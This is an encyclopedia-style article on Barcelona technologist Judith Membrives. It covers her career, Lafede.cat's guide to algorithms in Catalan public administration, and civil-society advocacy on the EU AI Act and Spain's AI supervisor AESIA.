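# Judith Membrives and digital-rights work in Catalan and Spanish civil society

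## Education and early career in design and technology

Judith Membrives i Llorens is a Barcelona technologist and university lecturer who works on artificial intelligence and human rights. She has degrees in philosophy and communication, and advised start-ups on product design. By March 2023 she was working at Lafede.cat, a Catalan federation of more than 120 organisations for development cooperation, human rights and peace. She also belongs to Algorights, a collaborative network that promotes civil-society participation in decisions about AI and human rights. Event organisers who invite her to speak on AI have introduced her by her affiliation with one of these two groups. Much of the attention she gets on AI policy in Spain probably comes from them, and above all from Lafede.cat's place on public advisory bodies.

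Three federations merged to form Lafede.cat in January 2013. According to Lafede.cat's *Presentation*, Catalan development NGOs had set up the first in 1989, human-rights groups the second in 1994 and peace groups the third in 1997. By the time of the merger, many organisations belonged to two or three of the federations, and all three shared premises that Barcelona City Council provided. Funding cuts sped up the merger. Members range from Amnesty International's Catalan section and the Catalan Red Cross to small solidarity associations. The annual report, *Memòria 2023* (2025), lists 128 members, nine of them observers. The federation calls its aim global justice, by which it means ending inequality both abroad and at home.

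A framework document that Lafede.cat has used since 2015 defines global justice as a change in the power relations that produce inequality. That definition easily covers AI, such as an algorithm that helps an official decide who receives a benefit. Lafede.cat says it joined the Catalan government's data ethics committee and the advisory council of the Catalan AI observatory in 2023 as a representative of civil society. The seats belong to the federation, not to Membrives personally, but they help explain why people would want to hear from the staff member who handles digital matters. AI has since become a standing part of the federation's work. The site menu on Lafede.cat's *15 recomanacions culturals de Lafede per un estiu ple de Justícia global* (2026), a page of summer cultural tips, lists it alongside migration, feminism and peace.

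There is less information about Algorights. Canòdrom's notice for a public debate on the European Union's AI law, *Cambios en "¿Cómo nos afecta la AI Act?"*, lists Membrives and Anabel Arias as members and describes the network in a single phrase.

The term "digital rights" recurs around Membrives's work. *Algoritmes i intel·ligència artificial al sector públic* (Jiménez Arandia, 2024), a guide that she coordinated and Lafede.cat published, uses it to refer to certain human rights that people have already won, rather than to new entitlements such as a right to broadband. According to the guide, algorithms and AI affect these rights, which need protection in a digital setting that keeps changing. On this view, a person denied a benefit by a computer has the same claim to equal treatment as one denied by a clerk.

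The EU AI Act, the law at the centre of the debate, has been in force since 1 August 2024 (Canals, *AI Act*, 2024). It divides uses of AI into four tiers of risk. Unacceptable uses are banned. High-risk uses are legal but carry most of the duties, limited-risk uses carry mainly duties of openness towards the people who deal with them, and minimal-risk uses carry almost none. A system's purpose matters more here than its technical sophistication. Jiménez Arandia contrasts programs that score benefit recipients for their risk of fraud with programs that recommend library books based on past loans. The fraud score may be the simpler software, but it can do far more harm.

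According to ACCIÓ (2025), the Catalan government's business agency, a provider that claims an exception from the high-risk rules must still register itself and its product in an EU database and give its assessment to the national supervisor on request. In Spain, that supervisor is the Spanish Agency for the Supervision of Artificial Intelligence (AESIA).

### Degrees

The fullest account of Membrives's education is a speaker's profile for *AI, Rights and Democracy*, a series of debates at Canòdrom, a Barcelona centre for digital and democratic innovation. The profile gives only the first name Judith, but the identification is safe because Canòdrom listed Judith Membrives of Lafede.cat as a speaker at the session on communication and journalism, and the programme has no other Judith. The profile dates from around spring 2023, because the write-up of the preceding session is dated 4 May 2023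 in the list of articles on Canòdrom's *6th Conference in Defense of Digital Rights*.

Membrives first completed three years of a philosophy degree. She seems to have left before finishing, since Spanish philosophy degrees normally take at least four years. She then graduated in communication, specialising in user-experience research and multimedia design, and later took a master's in contemporary philosophy with a specialisation in technoscientific studies. That field treats science and technology as one activity and studies the money, institutions and politics that shape it. Canòdrom does not explain why she switched from philosophy or later returned to it.

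Canòdrom does not give a university or a year for any of these studies. The best evidence about the master's is a report by Xarxa Punt TIC, the Catalan government's network of public computing centres, on an online talk Membrives gave on 30 March 2023. The English version says her master's was in philosophy for "contemporary techno-scientific and technical challenges of digitization" and places the degree at Lafede.cat. The translation has almost certainly combined her degree with her job, since Lafede.cat is a federation of NGOs and does not award master's degrees. Xarxa Punt TIC's Catalan bulletin of 22 March 2023 had announced her as "tècnica de digitalització de Lafede.cat". *Tècnica* is the adjective "technical", but it is also the ordinary job title for a woman in a specialist staff post.

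With the job removed, the mistranslated title describes a master's in philosophy for contemporary challenges, with some techno-scientific element. The Universitat Oberta de Catalunya (UOC), an online university based in Barcelona, has a master's in Philosophy for Contemporary Challenges, which the philosopher Marina Garcés directed, according to the University of Barcelona's *Marina Garcés*. Membrives also taught at the UOC. She probably took the master's there, though the evidence is nothing firmer than a reconstructed title. The mistranslation doesn't indicate where she took her communication degree. Both degrees must predate the end of March 2023, when Xarxa Punt TIC credited her with them.

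If the guess about the master's is right, Membrives may have encountered Garcés's ideas there. In an interview with *Retina*, a magazine of the newspaper *El País*, Garcés argued that technology itself is not the problem and that one should ask who creates it, out of what concerns and with what vision of society. Membrives has expressed similar views, telling her audience in the March 2023 talk that technology is not objective. Such views are common among critics of technology, so the similarity is not evidence of where she studied.

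### User-experience work and teaching

Canòdrom credits her with professional experience in technology consulting and innovation, without naming a firm. One job is easier to pin down. World IA Day's *Judith Membrives i Llorens*, an undated profile of her as a volunteer for that event, gives her occupation as user-experience advisor at the UXLab of Barcelona Activa, the city council's economic development agency, and lecturer at UOC-EIMT, the UOC's department of computing, multimedia and telecommunications. (The event is easy to misread. "IA" in its name stands for information architecture, the craft of arranging content so that people can find it. In Catalan and Spanish the same two letters stand for artificial intelligence.)

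User-experience (UX) research studies how people use a product, so that designers don't have to guess. The syllabus of Barcelona Activa's *Online course* on the subject covers the standard methods. Researchers interview people, or watch them where they would normally use the product, which is called contextual research. They also run surveys and focus groups. In card sorting, participants group labelled cards in a way that makes sense to them, which shows the designer where they would expect to find each item in a menu. In a usability test, the researcher gives someone a task, such as booking an appointment on a prototype website, and notes where the person hesitates, makes mistakes or gives up. The designer then changes the prototype and tests it again.

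The UXLab applies this to young companies. According to Barcelona Activa's *UX LAB*, a company must already have a minimum viable product, the simplest version that real customers can try. The lab's specialists review the product and the business goals with the founders and agree on a plan of work. This is followed by tests, interviews, surveys or sessions in which users help with the design, held in a room with equipment for observing and recording them. The aim is to help the company base decisions on evidence and to improve usability, perceived value and conversion rates, which measure the share of visitors who do what the company hopes, such as buying or signing up. The description covers the lab in general and does not include her own clients or projects there.

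UX research is useful training for someone who would later write and speak about automated decisions, because it teaches the habit of checking what a system does to the people who encounter it. But it focuses on users, and the people with most at stake in an automated decision are often not users. When a program scores benefit claims for fraud, the user is the official who reads the score. A lab could make that official's screen very clear without helping a claimant whose score is wrong. A company that tracks conversion rates also wants people to finish the process, whereas a rights organisation may want to ask whether the service should exist. Membrives does not draw this contrast in either profile, but it gives some idea of how different her two fields are.

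At the time of the World IA Day profile, Membrives lectured in the UOC department that covers computing and multimedia. By spring 2023, according to Canòdrom, she was teaching design and the philosophy of technology at university level alongside her job at Lafede.cat. The philosophy of technology was a new subject in her teaching, and it fits her master's degree. Canòdrom does not name the university, so it is unclear whether she was still at the UOC.

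Canòdrom also describes her as strongly connected to grassroots hacktivist movements and to the associations of her town. Hacktivism is political activism by technical means, which can include attacking websites, writing free software, running servers outside the big companies or teaching people to encrypt their messages. Canòdrom names no group or activity, so it is impossible to tell which kind of hacktivism it means, or whether she was a member, an organiser or a sympathiser. It gives no details about the local associations either. These ties still matter for the order of events because they suggest that she was involved in activism and community life independently of her job at the federation.

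### From products to power

World IA Day's profile of Membrives probably came before Canòdrom's, because it gives the UXLab as her current workplace and leaves out Lafede.cat, while Canòdrom's mentions consulting only as part of her experience. World IA Day describes her as a technologist in the field of user experience, concerned with interactions that "improve the products and services" and with guiding start-ups towards innovation, whereas Canòdrom says she had spent more than four years in independent research on the relationship between power, technology and their narratives.

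"Narratives" here presumably means the stories people tell about what technology is and what it will do for them. Canòdrom doesn't define the word, but the guide Membrives coordinated at Lafede.cat opens with a call for new narratives about technology. In the guide, Jiménez Arandia argues against the belief that automating a process is always a good idea. Officials who hold that belief will buy the software.

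Membrives began working on human rights more than four years before spring 2023, so by early 2019 at the latest, and she may well have been advising start-ups then. The dates therefore don't really support the idea that she gave up consulting to work for human rights. She studied philosophy before design. World IA Day's profile already lists artificial intelligence among her interests and describes a design philosophy with "strong principles of social responsibility in terms of gender and diversity". Her mantra in that profile, "Ask all the questions", is consistent with both consulting and criticism.

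Speakers often write, or at least approve, these short biographies and tailor them to the occasion, so some of the difference between the profiles may only reflect their audiences. Information architects would want to hear about products and services, while people at a series on AI, rights and democracy would want to hear about power. Membrives clearly changed employers, and the people she worked for changed too, from founders with a product to improve at Barcelona Activa to NGOs with a political aim at Lafede.cat. How far her convictions changed is much harder to judge from two paragraphs of publicity. Neither profile gives a reason or a date for the move, or makes clear whether the independent research led to the job or ran alongside it.

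According to her Canòdrom profile, Membrives was preparing doctoral research on AI in spring 2023. The profile gives no more specific topic, university or supervisor. It also does not show that she had enrolled, since preparing a doctorate can mean anything from drafting a proposal to waiting for a place. Lafede.cat's guide of January 2024 does not settle whether she went ahead. Its credits mention the doctorates of two contributors, Sara Suárez-Gonzalo and Javier Sánchez Monedero, but give only Membrives's name, so the absence of a doctorate there means little. This evidence does not support calling her a doctoral candidate or a doctor.

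## Work at Lafede.cat and the guide to algorithms in public administration

Membrives was Lafede.cat's *tècnica de digitalització*, or digitalisation officer, by March 2023, but her starting date is uncertain. Lafede.cat reports that its staff grew during 2023, so she may have joined then, but she could have come earlier because the federation had already taken up AI. Canòdrom's spring 2023 programme gives the same Catalan title, while the English profile on Canòdrom's site calls her a "digitalization impact technician". "Impact" is probably a mistranslation of *incidència*, Lafede.cat's usual word for political advocacy. If so, her job already included lobbying on digital matters.

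She has also been called digital-rights coordinator. That title doesn't appear in any of these 2023 notices, so it is probably the later one, but it is unclear when it changed or whether the change was a promotion or a new name for the same work. Lafede.cat's *Resultats 2024* (2024) puts the staff at thirteen, and titles may not mean much in an organisation this small.

It is also uncertain whether she still holds the post in late 2026. AI still appears in the site menu on Lafede.cat's *Estratègies per guanyar el relat* (2026), an October notice for a gathering of NGO communicators, but the organisation could have continued that work without her.

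In March 2023 she spoke for the federation's Digitalisation and Human Rights Group. According to Xarxa Punt TIC's *Artificial intelligence human rights and education*, she presented the group's work alongside cases of public policy that involved AI, and argued that people should supervise AI at its most vulnerable points. There is little information about who belonged to the group, but it presumably brought together member organisations to deal with one specific question, as Lafede.cat's working groups generally do.

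In early 2023, Lafede.cat took its views on AI and feminism to a United Nations meeting on women's rights. It also surveyed its members' needs and then ran a digitalisation laboratory, in which twelve organisations worked on choosing technology that fits their values. Membrives's background in user research would have suited the laboratory well, but Lafede.cat does not say in its summary of the year who ran it.

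### The guide and its four parts of a system

The best-documented work from her time at the federation is the January 2024 guide to algorithms and AI in the public sector. Its author, Pablo Jiménez Arandia, is a journalist who covers the social and political effects of technology. Membrives coordinated the guide and did the final review. Three specialists also contributed: Sara Suárez-Gonzalo, a communication researcher at the UOC; Javier Sánchez Monedero, a computer scientist at the University of Córdoba; and Paula Boet, a policy adviser at Barcelona City Council. Jiménez Arandia quotes all three but not Membrives. The guide is therefore better evidence of what Lafede.cat was willing to publish than of her own opinions, although a coordinator normally has a say in who contributes and what a publication covers.

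The guide is for officials who may buy or build an automated decision system. Jiménez Arandia uses the term for a process that applies data, algorithms and sometimes AI to a public service or decision, and he counts the institution around the software as part of the system. Most of these systems only advise an official, who formally makes the decision. Jiménez Arandia doesn't find this very reassuring, because people tend to trust machines too much, and an official who approves whatever the system recommends is in practice letting it decide.

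He also distinguishes automation that copies a human procedure from automation that replaces it with a different one. Suppose a language school gives out places by family income. A computer that sorts the applications will get the same result as a clerk, only faster. But a computer that estimates whether a prisoner will reoffend uses different information and a different method from a psychologist who interviews the prisoner, so nobody can assume that the result is the same judgement at a lower price.

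To show where such systems go wrong, Jiménez Arandia borrows a division from AlgorithmWatch, a German NGO, into data, objective, model and application.

Data come first because the rest of the system depends on them. An administration has to check that it has the data it needs in a usable digital form and that the law allows this use of them, since public bodies can often use personal data only for narrow purposes. Even good data are incomplete. Suárez-Gonzalo points out that sociologists disagree about what makes a teenager drop out of school, so it is hard to know what a program that predicts dropping out should measure. She adds that there tend to be less data about older people, women and people on low incomes than about young people, men and the rich.

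The guide's main example here is RisCanvi, which Catalan prisons had been using for more than a decade by 2024. It gives each prisoner a risk level based on dozens of factors, including criminal record, behaviour in prison, addictions, and family and social ties outside. The result goes to prison staff and to the judges who decide on parole or a move to an open regime. NGOs and lawyers have warned that such factors can perpetuate existing discrimination in the prisons. For example, a migrant whose family lives abroad may seem to have little support, and would then appear more dangerous for a reason that has little to do with his conduct.

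An administration must also define its objective by naming the problem and deciding in advance how it will tell whether the system works. Sánchez Monedero says that officials sometimes forget the second step. One example is predictive policing software, which uses past crimes to forecast where new ones will happen so that police can send more patrols there. According to Jiménez Arandia, several administrations in the United States and China spent millions on it and then cancelled it because they could not show that it reduced crime.

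The model is the set of rules that turns data into a result. Programmers can write the rules themselves or use AI training techniques that derive them from data. Either way, somebody has to decide which facts count. In the summer of 2020, the pandemic prevented British students from sitting their university-entrance exams, so the regulator Ofqual used software to assign grades. The model used very little information and gave more weight to a school's past results than to the student's own work. This put brilliant students at a disadvantage if their school had rarely produced top grades. The software mostly lowered the grades of students at state schools while keeping or raising those at private schools. After students protested, the government dropped the system and went back to teachers' assessments.

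Application covers what happens once people use the system. VioGén, a system of Spain's Interior Ministry, estimates the danger to a woman who has reported violence by a man, using information about both of them and their relationship. Police use the score to decide how to protect her. Jiménez Arandia reports that many women lack legal and psychological support when they answer the questions, and that many police officers have little training in gender violence, so they may record the answers badly. A frightened woman who leaves out an earlier threat will get a lower score, however good the formula is. Even an accurate score won't help much if the police have too few officers to protect the women with high scores.

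The division is useful because each fault needs a different remedy. A better formula might have fixed Ofqual's grades, but VioGén needs trained officers and lawyers at least as much as it needs better statistics. The guide gives no error rates for RisCanvi or VioGén and does not compare them with the judges and police officers who would otherwise decide alone. Its cases therefore show how these systems can fail, but not how often they fail or whether people deciding alone would do better.

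### What the guide recommends

The first of Jiménez Arandia's seven recommendations is to involve the people whom a system will affect. A programmer is unlikely to know what life is like for a woman who has migrated alone to Catalonia. He therefore advises administrations to identify the affected groups and include their representatives in working groups with technicians and officials, from the first design to the final monitoring. People in precarious situations may need money and flexible hours to take part. Anyone the designers overlooked should also have a quick way to complain. As a model, he suggests the Citizens' Biometrics Council, in which the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, brought together members of the public to debate technologies that collect data about the body.

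The guide also recommends algorithmic impact assessments, which study the harm a system may do in the place where it will operate, much as town planners have to assess environmental damage before a project goes ahead. These are best done before launch, while it's still possible to abandon the project, and repeated at intervals, with the results published. An audit, by contrast, checks a system against set criteria such as bias, privacy or legal compliance. Large technology companies audit their own products, and consultancies charge high fees for audits. Jiménez Arandia prefers independent researchers and regulators with real autonomy, and would include activists and journalists, who have uncovered many of the recent abuses.

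The guide calls for public registers of algorithms to make administrations answerable. A register would list each system with its purpose, data, inner workings and developer, in language that non-specialists can follow. Suárez-Gonzalo wants citizens to have some real influence over the systems as well as information about them. Jiménez Arandia concedes that existing registers mostly list harmless systems or give few details, and that they leave out the impact assessments, which a person with a grievance would most want to read.

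Lafede.cat took up this weakness a few months later in *Ara justícia global!* (2024), which set out sixty demands for the Catalan election of 12 May 2024, four of them on AI and digitalisation. The federation wanted a register of every automation and decision-support algorithm that Catalan administrations use and that affects people's lives, and a place in the bodies that create and monitor the register. It also asked for a ban on all uses of emotion recognition (software that infers feelings from signs such as facial expression), which the guide does not discuss. It called for public money to help NGOs adopt free and open technology, and for measures to reduce the administration's dependence on large technology companies. These are the federation's positions, and Membrives's part in drafting them is unknown.

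The guide most clearly reflects its origins in a global-justice federation when it discusses inequality between the global North and South. Badly paid workers in Africa, Asia and Latin America label data and moderate content to help train AI that companies in the North sell. Data centres use large amounts of water and energy, and firms have begun to move them to southern countries that already suffer from drought. Jiménez Arandia asks administrations to consider these effects when they buy technology, and to learn from ideas about algorithmic governance from the South. This is probably the hardest recommendation to follow, because a Catalan town council can ask a supplier where its data labellers work but has little power over their wages.

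The next two recommendations, on public capacity and dependence on private firms, overlap because administrations buy systems from companies and then pay other companies to check them. Boet objects that administrations need the knowledge to supervise the systems themselves, and Jiménez Arandia complains that even the new national supervisor, AESIA, relied on outside firms for its design. He recommends training officials, using experts already on staff and setting up independent oversight bodies. The guide favours standard purchasing clauses with stricter safeguards, which the European Commission and several cities have drafted. These clauses look like the easiest of all the measures, since a council has far more leverage before it signs a contract than after the system has failed.

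The last recommendation is to use restorative justice, which focuses on the harm to the victim rather than on punishing the offender. In Australia, the Robodebt system wrongly demanded money from hundreds of thousands of people on benefits, and in the Netherlands an anti-fraud system falsely accused thousands of families, most of them of migrant origin. Governments mainly responded with compensation, but Jiménez Arandia thinks that money alone cannot repair the emotional and moral damage. He proposes that residents' groups meet the politicians and technicians responsible for a system, discuss why it did harm and agree on guarantees that it won't happen again. He admits that this approach is largely unexplored. It would also do little for someone still waiting for a wrong decision to be reversed.

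### Risk scores and human judgement

The guide's case against risk scores would be stronger if it dealt with the best argument for them, that unaided human judgement is often worse. A judge without RisCanvi still has to guess whether a prisoner will reoffend. She will probably look at his record, his addictions and his family, the same sensitive facts that worry the critics, but nobody can see how much weight she gives to each. Another judge might weigh them differently. A formula gives the same answer to the same facts, and researchers can test it on thousands of cases to see whether it treats migrants more harshly, which is much harder to do with a judge.

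There is good evidence for this view. In *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000), William Grove and colleagues compared experts' judgements with formulas across 136 studies of health and behaviour. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Experts often did as well, but were clearly better in only a small minority of the studies. These results put the burden of proof on anyone who assumes that a person would do better than a formula. They don't prove that RisCanvi does better than Catalan judges, because a formula can be badly made or out of date.

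The evidence on VioGén is more mixed. Adam Satariano and Roser Toll Pifarré reported in *The New York Times* in July 2024 that, by government figures, repeat attacks had fallen from 40% of gender-violence cases to about 15% since the system began. They also reported a judicial review of 98 killings, in which 55 of the women had received a negligible or low risk score. Neither figure is conclusive. Laws, policing and attitudes also changed over those years, so VioGén may account for only part of the fall. And even with a good score, many of the women killed will have been rated low risk if most women get that rating. For example, if police rated 90,000 women as low risk and 10,000 as high risk, and 2 in every 10,000 of the first group and 10 in every 10,000 of the second were killed, the high-risk group would be in five times as much danger, yet 18 of the 28 deaths would be among women rated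 low risk.

This is still a serious problem if a low score leads the police to offer little protection. The Interior Ministry introduced a revised version, VioGén 2, in 2025, so criticism of the original formula may not apply to the current one. But the weaknesses Jiménez Arandia found in how police collect the answers would affect any version.

In reply to the statistical argument, Sánchez Monedero says that these models capture how a population behaves but leave out the assessment of the individual, which is sometimes acceptable and sometimes not. If 30 out of 100 prisoners with a certain profile reoffend, the score doesn't show which 30 will, but often the judge can't tell either. Knowing the individual helps only if people who depart from a score because of what they know make better decisions than they would by following it, and the guide offers no evidence that they do.

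The reply is stronger as a point about fairness. A prisoner who stays in prison because other men with his profile reoffended can reasonably complain that he is being punished for what they did, even if the prediction is accurate. A woman who gets police protection she turns out not to need has much less to complain about. The objection therefore counts for more against RisCanvi than against VioGén, where the main danger is a score that is too low. Jiménez Arandia treats both as risk meters and doesn't develop the difference. Boet goes further and says that nobody should even consider using AI for predictive policing or fraud detection. So broad a rule is hard to defend without knowing how well officials would do the same work alone.

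The guide's glossary includes a now outdated description of AI from AlgoRace, a group that writes about algorithmic discrimination for social movements. AlgoRace says that AI does not reason about knowledge but only calculates fast, so a calculator might count as intelligent too. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, which no calculator could have done. Paul Erdős posed the conjecture in 1946, and it concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026) reports that nine outside mathematicians verified the proof.

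The guide's case against risk scoring depends very little on that line. RisCanvi turns a list of recorded facts into a risk level, and improvements in other AI systems' mathematical ability would not make its data less skewed or its results easier for a prisoner to challenge. AI progress does weaken one of Sánchez Monedero's points, that computers make no use of the qualitative information social workers rely on. Current language models can read case notes and interviews, so a future system might consider a good deal of the individual context that RisCanvi misses. But it would also absorb the prejudices of whoever wrote the notes, and a prisoner would probably find its conclusions harder to contest than a score built from a known list of factors.

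### The Oxfam Intermón volume

Membrives had a smaller role in *Los engranajes de la máquina* (Abrougui, Chander and colleagues, 2024), a larger publication released at the end of 2024. It examines how AI affects inequality, in ten chapters on subjects ranging from the environment and the war in Gaza to gig work and elections. Barcelona City Council's global-justice department published it, and Oxfam Intermón, the Spanish branch of Oxfam, chose the topics and contributors through a collective consultation. The credits list Membrives as one of eleven reviewers but do not specify which chapters she read or what she changed.

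She again worked with people from the guide. Suárez-Gonzalo wrote the introduction and Jiménez Arandia wrote a chapter on the automation of social benefits. The volume has a wider scope than the guide. Its structure comes from a framework for measuring inequality that Oxfam developed with two London universities, based on the ideas of the economist Amartya Sen. The framework covers seven areas of life, such as health, education and decent work, and the editors added geopolitical influence and environmental impact. This let them look at people who never use AI or face a decision made by it, but who live near a data centre or work in the AI supply chain.

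Suárez-Gonzalo objects in her introduction to the common remark that AI has come to stay. She writes that AI did not come but was brought, and she wants to know by whom and for what purpose. Membrives had made a similar point about the power relations behind technology in a talk in March 2023, but that does not make the volume's conclusions hers. Abrougui and colleagues wrote without editorial guidelines on content, and the volume opens with a notice that the publishers and other authors do not necessarily share each contributor's views. As a reviewer, Membrives has even less responsibility for those views than a fellow author does.

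## Talks, coalitions and press work on AI regulation

The fullest published account of Membrives's views on AI comes from a one-hour online talk she gave on 30 March 2023 about AI, human rights and the future of education. According to Xarxa Punt TIC, which organised the talk, she described AI as a set of technologies and research fields that aims to create machines that imitate aspects of human beings. She added that AI had no internationally agreed definition yet and that a European law was due that year.

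She was roughly right on both points. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, had adopted a definition in 2019, according to *Proyecto de Ley Orgánica para el buen uso y la gobernanza* (2026), a Congreso de los Diputados briefing for Spanish MPs. But that definition was only a recommendation, and the EU was still negotiating its own wording. The law took a little longer than she expected, with negotiators reaching a deal in December 2023 and the final text dating from June 2024.

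She mainly argued that AI reflects the power relations between humans because humans create it, and that people therefore need to supervise its most vulnerable points. She also said that ignoring the inequalities in databases would perpetuate and magnify them.

The claim about databases is easy to defend. Suppose teachers at a school have long steered the children of migrants away from advanced maths. The school's records will show few of these children doing well in it, and a program that learns from the records will recommend the class to few of them. Software can magnify the inequality if the school follows these recommendations, because next year's records may then show an even wider gap. A researcher can also use the same records to measure the gap, which can help to correct the injustice.

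The claim about power is harder to assess, because power relations run through textbooks and exams too. It is most useful as advice to ask who chose a program's goal and who suffers when the program is wrong. Her call for human supervision faces a problem Jiménez Arandia raises in the guide, that people tend to trust machines too much.

### Public debates and the press

That spring Membrives also joined a panel on AI and journalism at Canòdrom, probably in May 2023. Canòdrom's *Session 3* lists her under Lafede.cat and does not mention Algorights. The other speakers were Patricia Ventura, a communication consultant with a doctorate in ethics and AI; Carles Planas Bou, a technology reporter at *El Periódico*; and Enric Borràs, deputy editor of the newspaper *Ara*. Canòdrom asked the panel where the line falls between tools that help journalists and tools that replace them. It also asked what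 happens to journalism when newsrooms adopt tools that benefit technology corporations with little respect for privacy. Canòdrom put a recording online, but its written notice does not include Membrives's answers.

Membrives appeared as a member of Algorights at another Canòdrom event, a talk on the EU AI Act with Anabel Arias. Canòdrom's *¿Cómo nos afecta la AI Act?* gives no date but calls the Act a "European proposal", which suggests the talk took place before the law's adoption in mid-2024. Canòdrom organised it with Algorights and the Decidim Association, which supports a free-software platform for public participation. Membrives and Arias were to explain the law and then open a debate with a panel of technology and policy experts. The audience would consider whether the Act protects everyone equally and whether anyone can feel safe under it. The talk is the clearest evidence of what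 Membrives has done within Algorights, and it was more public education than lobbying.

By 2025 Membrives had become head of AI and Human Rights at Lafede.cat, according to Accent Obert's *Speaking badly of the internet is forbidden at Xnet*, which spells her first name "Judit". That year she moderated the closing debate at Fira Literal, a Barcelona book fair, on whether technology can be emancipatory. The speakers were the digital activist Simona Levi, the thinker Ingrid Guardiola and the activist David Fernández. Levi argued that the internet is a democratic infrastructure and that the real problem is institutions handing public services to large technology companies when better and cheaper alternatives exist. Because Membrives was moderating, Levi's optimism is not evidence of her own view.

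These accounts come from event organisers and a specialist website. None is a newspaper interview or an article under her own name, and only the March 2023 account quotes her. They therefore show the subjects she speaks about much more clearly than her position on particular rules.

She does not discuss in any of them whether advanced AI could escape human control. Her March 2023 call for human supervision was about biased data and unequal power, and does not indicate a view on that question either way.

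### The letters on the EU AI Act

The detailed demands come from coalitions. Algorights was involved early and signed a European statement, published by AlgorithmWatch, that urged EU institutions and governments to put fundamental rights first in the Act. The statement is almost certainly the 2021 position of 123 organisations on which Spanish groups later based their own letter, because the two texts share a nearly identical passage about mass surveillance and inequality.

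The Spanish letter is dated 17 May 2023. In July, Spain was due to take over the presidency of the Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate laws, and lead the final talks on the Act. According to Statewatch's *Open Letter to the Spanish Presidency of the Council* (2023), eight groups drafted and coordinated the letter, including Lafede.cat, Algorights, the transparency foundation Civio and the consumer federation CECU. The 61 signatories included Amnesty International, Oxfam Intermón, archivists' associations and a federation of Catalan parents' groups. Besides changes to the law, they asked for a high-level meeting before the presidency began and for assurances from the Spanish government about how it would protect fundamental rights.

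On 5 October 2023, when Spain held the presidency of the EU Council, IA Ciudadana (2023), a coalition of sixteen Spanish organisations, published a shorter declaration with much the same demands. The declaration does not list the coalition's members, but Lafede.cat posted it on its own website, so the federation almost certainly belonged. Algorights was probably also a member.

Neither text names any individual. Membrives was speaking for Lafede.cat's digital-rights group seven weeks before the May letter, so she may well have helped write it, but there is no direct evidence that she drafted, signed or presented any of these documents.

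The Act that the EU adopted in 2024 met some of the demands in part and few of them in full.

| Demand of May 2023 | EU AI Act as adopted in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Ban remote biometric identification in public places (such as face recognition by street cameras), live or on recordings, without exceptions | Bans live use by police, with exceptions such as finding missing people or preventing a terrorist attack; allows use on recordings as high-risk |
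| Ban crime prediction by public authorities | Bans predictions about individuals that rest solely on profiling or personality traits |
| Ban individual risk assessment of migrants | Allows it as high-risk |
| Ban emotion recognition | Bans it at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons |
| Treat every system on the Act's list of sensitive uses as high-risk | Lets providers claim an exception for minor tasks, but never for a system that profiles people |
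| Register every public use of AI, whatever the risk | Makes public authorities register high-risk uses; entries on policing and migration are not public |
| Make everyone who uses a high-risk system assess its impact on rights first, with affected groups, and publish the result | Requires an assessment from public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and some banks and insurers; does not oblige them to involve affected groups |
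| Give people rights to an explanation, a complaint and collective redress | Gives a right to an explanation of many high-risk decisions, lets anyone complain to the supervisor and allows some collective actions |
| Keep fundamental rights out of technical standards | Relies on standards for high-risk duties, including those on biased data |

It is hard to tell how much the Spanish groups influenced the result, because organisations all over Europe and many members of the European Parliament were asking for similar things.

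### Arguments against stricter rules

The best argument for letting police use face recognition in public is that, if a kidnapper had just taken a girl through a railway station, searching the station's cameras could find her in minutes. A ban without exceptions would forbid that search. The 61 organisations answered that such practices lead to mass surveillance. To find one girl, the system has to scan every face that passes, and once a city has the cameras, a later government can use them to find demonstrators. Greater accuracy would not remove this worry, because it would make demonstrators easier to find too. The Act normally requires a judge or an independent authority to approve each live search. This requirement handles the kidnapping case quite well, but it does much less about the risk of having the cameras, which must be installed beforehand.

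The dispute over high-risk systems is more technical and probably affects more people. The Act's list covers whole fields, such as recruitment and education. Governments in the Council wanted extra conditions because the list would otherwise catch harmless software. A program that only puts CVs into a standard format would face the same duties as one that ranks applicants. The signatories of the May letter replied that the conditions would give companies too much discretion and lead to different practice in different countries. IA Ciudadana wrote that the wolf should not decide whether to look after the hens, and complained that large technology companies had won the right to assess themselves.

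The adopted text seems better than classing everything on the list as high-risk. A provider can claim an exception for a narrow or preparatory task, but not for a system that profiles people. RisCanvi and VioGén, the risk scores for prisoners and for women who report violence, both rate individuals, so their providers could not use the exception. They might still fall outside the Act, which does not cover software that only follows rules written by people. The coalition's complaint is stronger for systems that don't profile anyone, because the provider first decides whether the exception applies and a supervisor has to notice if that decision is wrong.

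Companies also had a good argument about timing, because many of the technical standards explaining how to meet the high-risk duties were late, and firms could hardly design products to meet standards that did not yet exist. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a "digital omnibus", a package of changes that included a delay. Spain's digital ministry held a public consultation on the proposal from 23 January to 8 February 2026, seeking ways to make the Act easier to apply without unnecessary burdens while respecting fundamental rights (Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública, 2026).

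The EU adopted the amending regulation on 8 July 2026, according to the Congreso de los Diputados, less than a month before most of the high-risk duties were due to begin in August. The Commission had proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest, and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The final regulation appears to keep those dates. The delay does not affect the bans, which have applied since February 2025. The original Act already gave public authorities until August 2030 to make high-risk systems already in use comply with it.

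The delay is easier to justify for a manufacturer of medical scanners, which needs to know which tests its product must pass, than for a council that scores benefit claims. A council can ask claimants how a system affects them without waiting for a standard. The organisations behind the May letter had also argued that technical standards were the wrong tool for judging effects on rights, and pointed out that industry dominates the bodies that write them.

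### AESIA and Spain's AI bill

Lafede.cat and Algorights began lobbying on AESIA, Spain's planned AI supervisor, before they turned to the Spanish presidency. In September 2022 they and five other groups drafted an open letter to the Spanish government about the agency. Sixty organisations signed it, according to Statewatch's *Spain*, including two taxi drivers' groups from Barcelona. The signatories welcomed the agency but wanted it to be independent, to oversee public bodies as well as companies, and to make algorithms open to audit. They also asked for a formal channel between the government and civil society, and for civil society to help design the agency. The first dated evidence of Membrives at Lafede.cat is from six months later, so she may not have been there yet.

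The BOE (2023), Spain's official gazette, published AESIA's statute as a royal decree of 22 August 2023. The agency belongs to the digital ministry, which also promotes Spanish AI companies, so it is less independent than the signatories wanted. The EU Act requires national supervisors to exercise their powers independently, but a ministry can still influence an agency through the agency's budget and appointments. In its October 2023 declaration, IA Ciudadana was still asking for clear information about how citizens could take part in the bodies that supervise AI.

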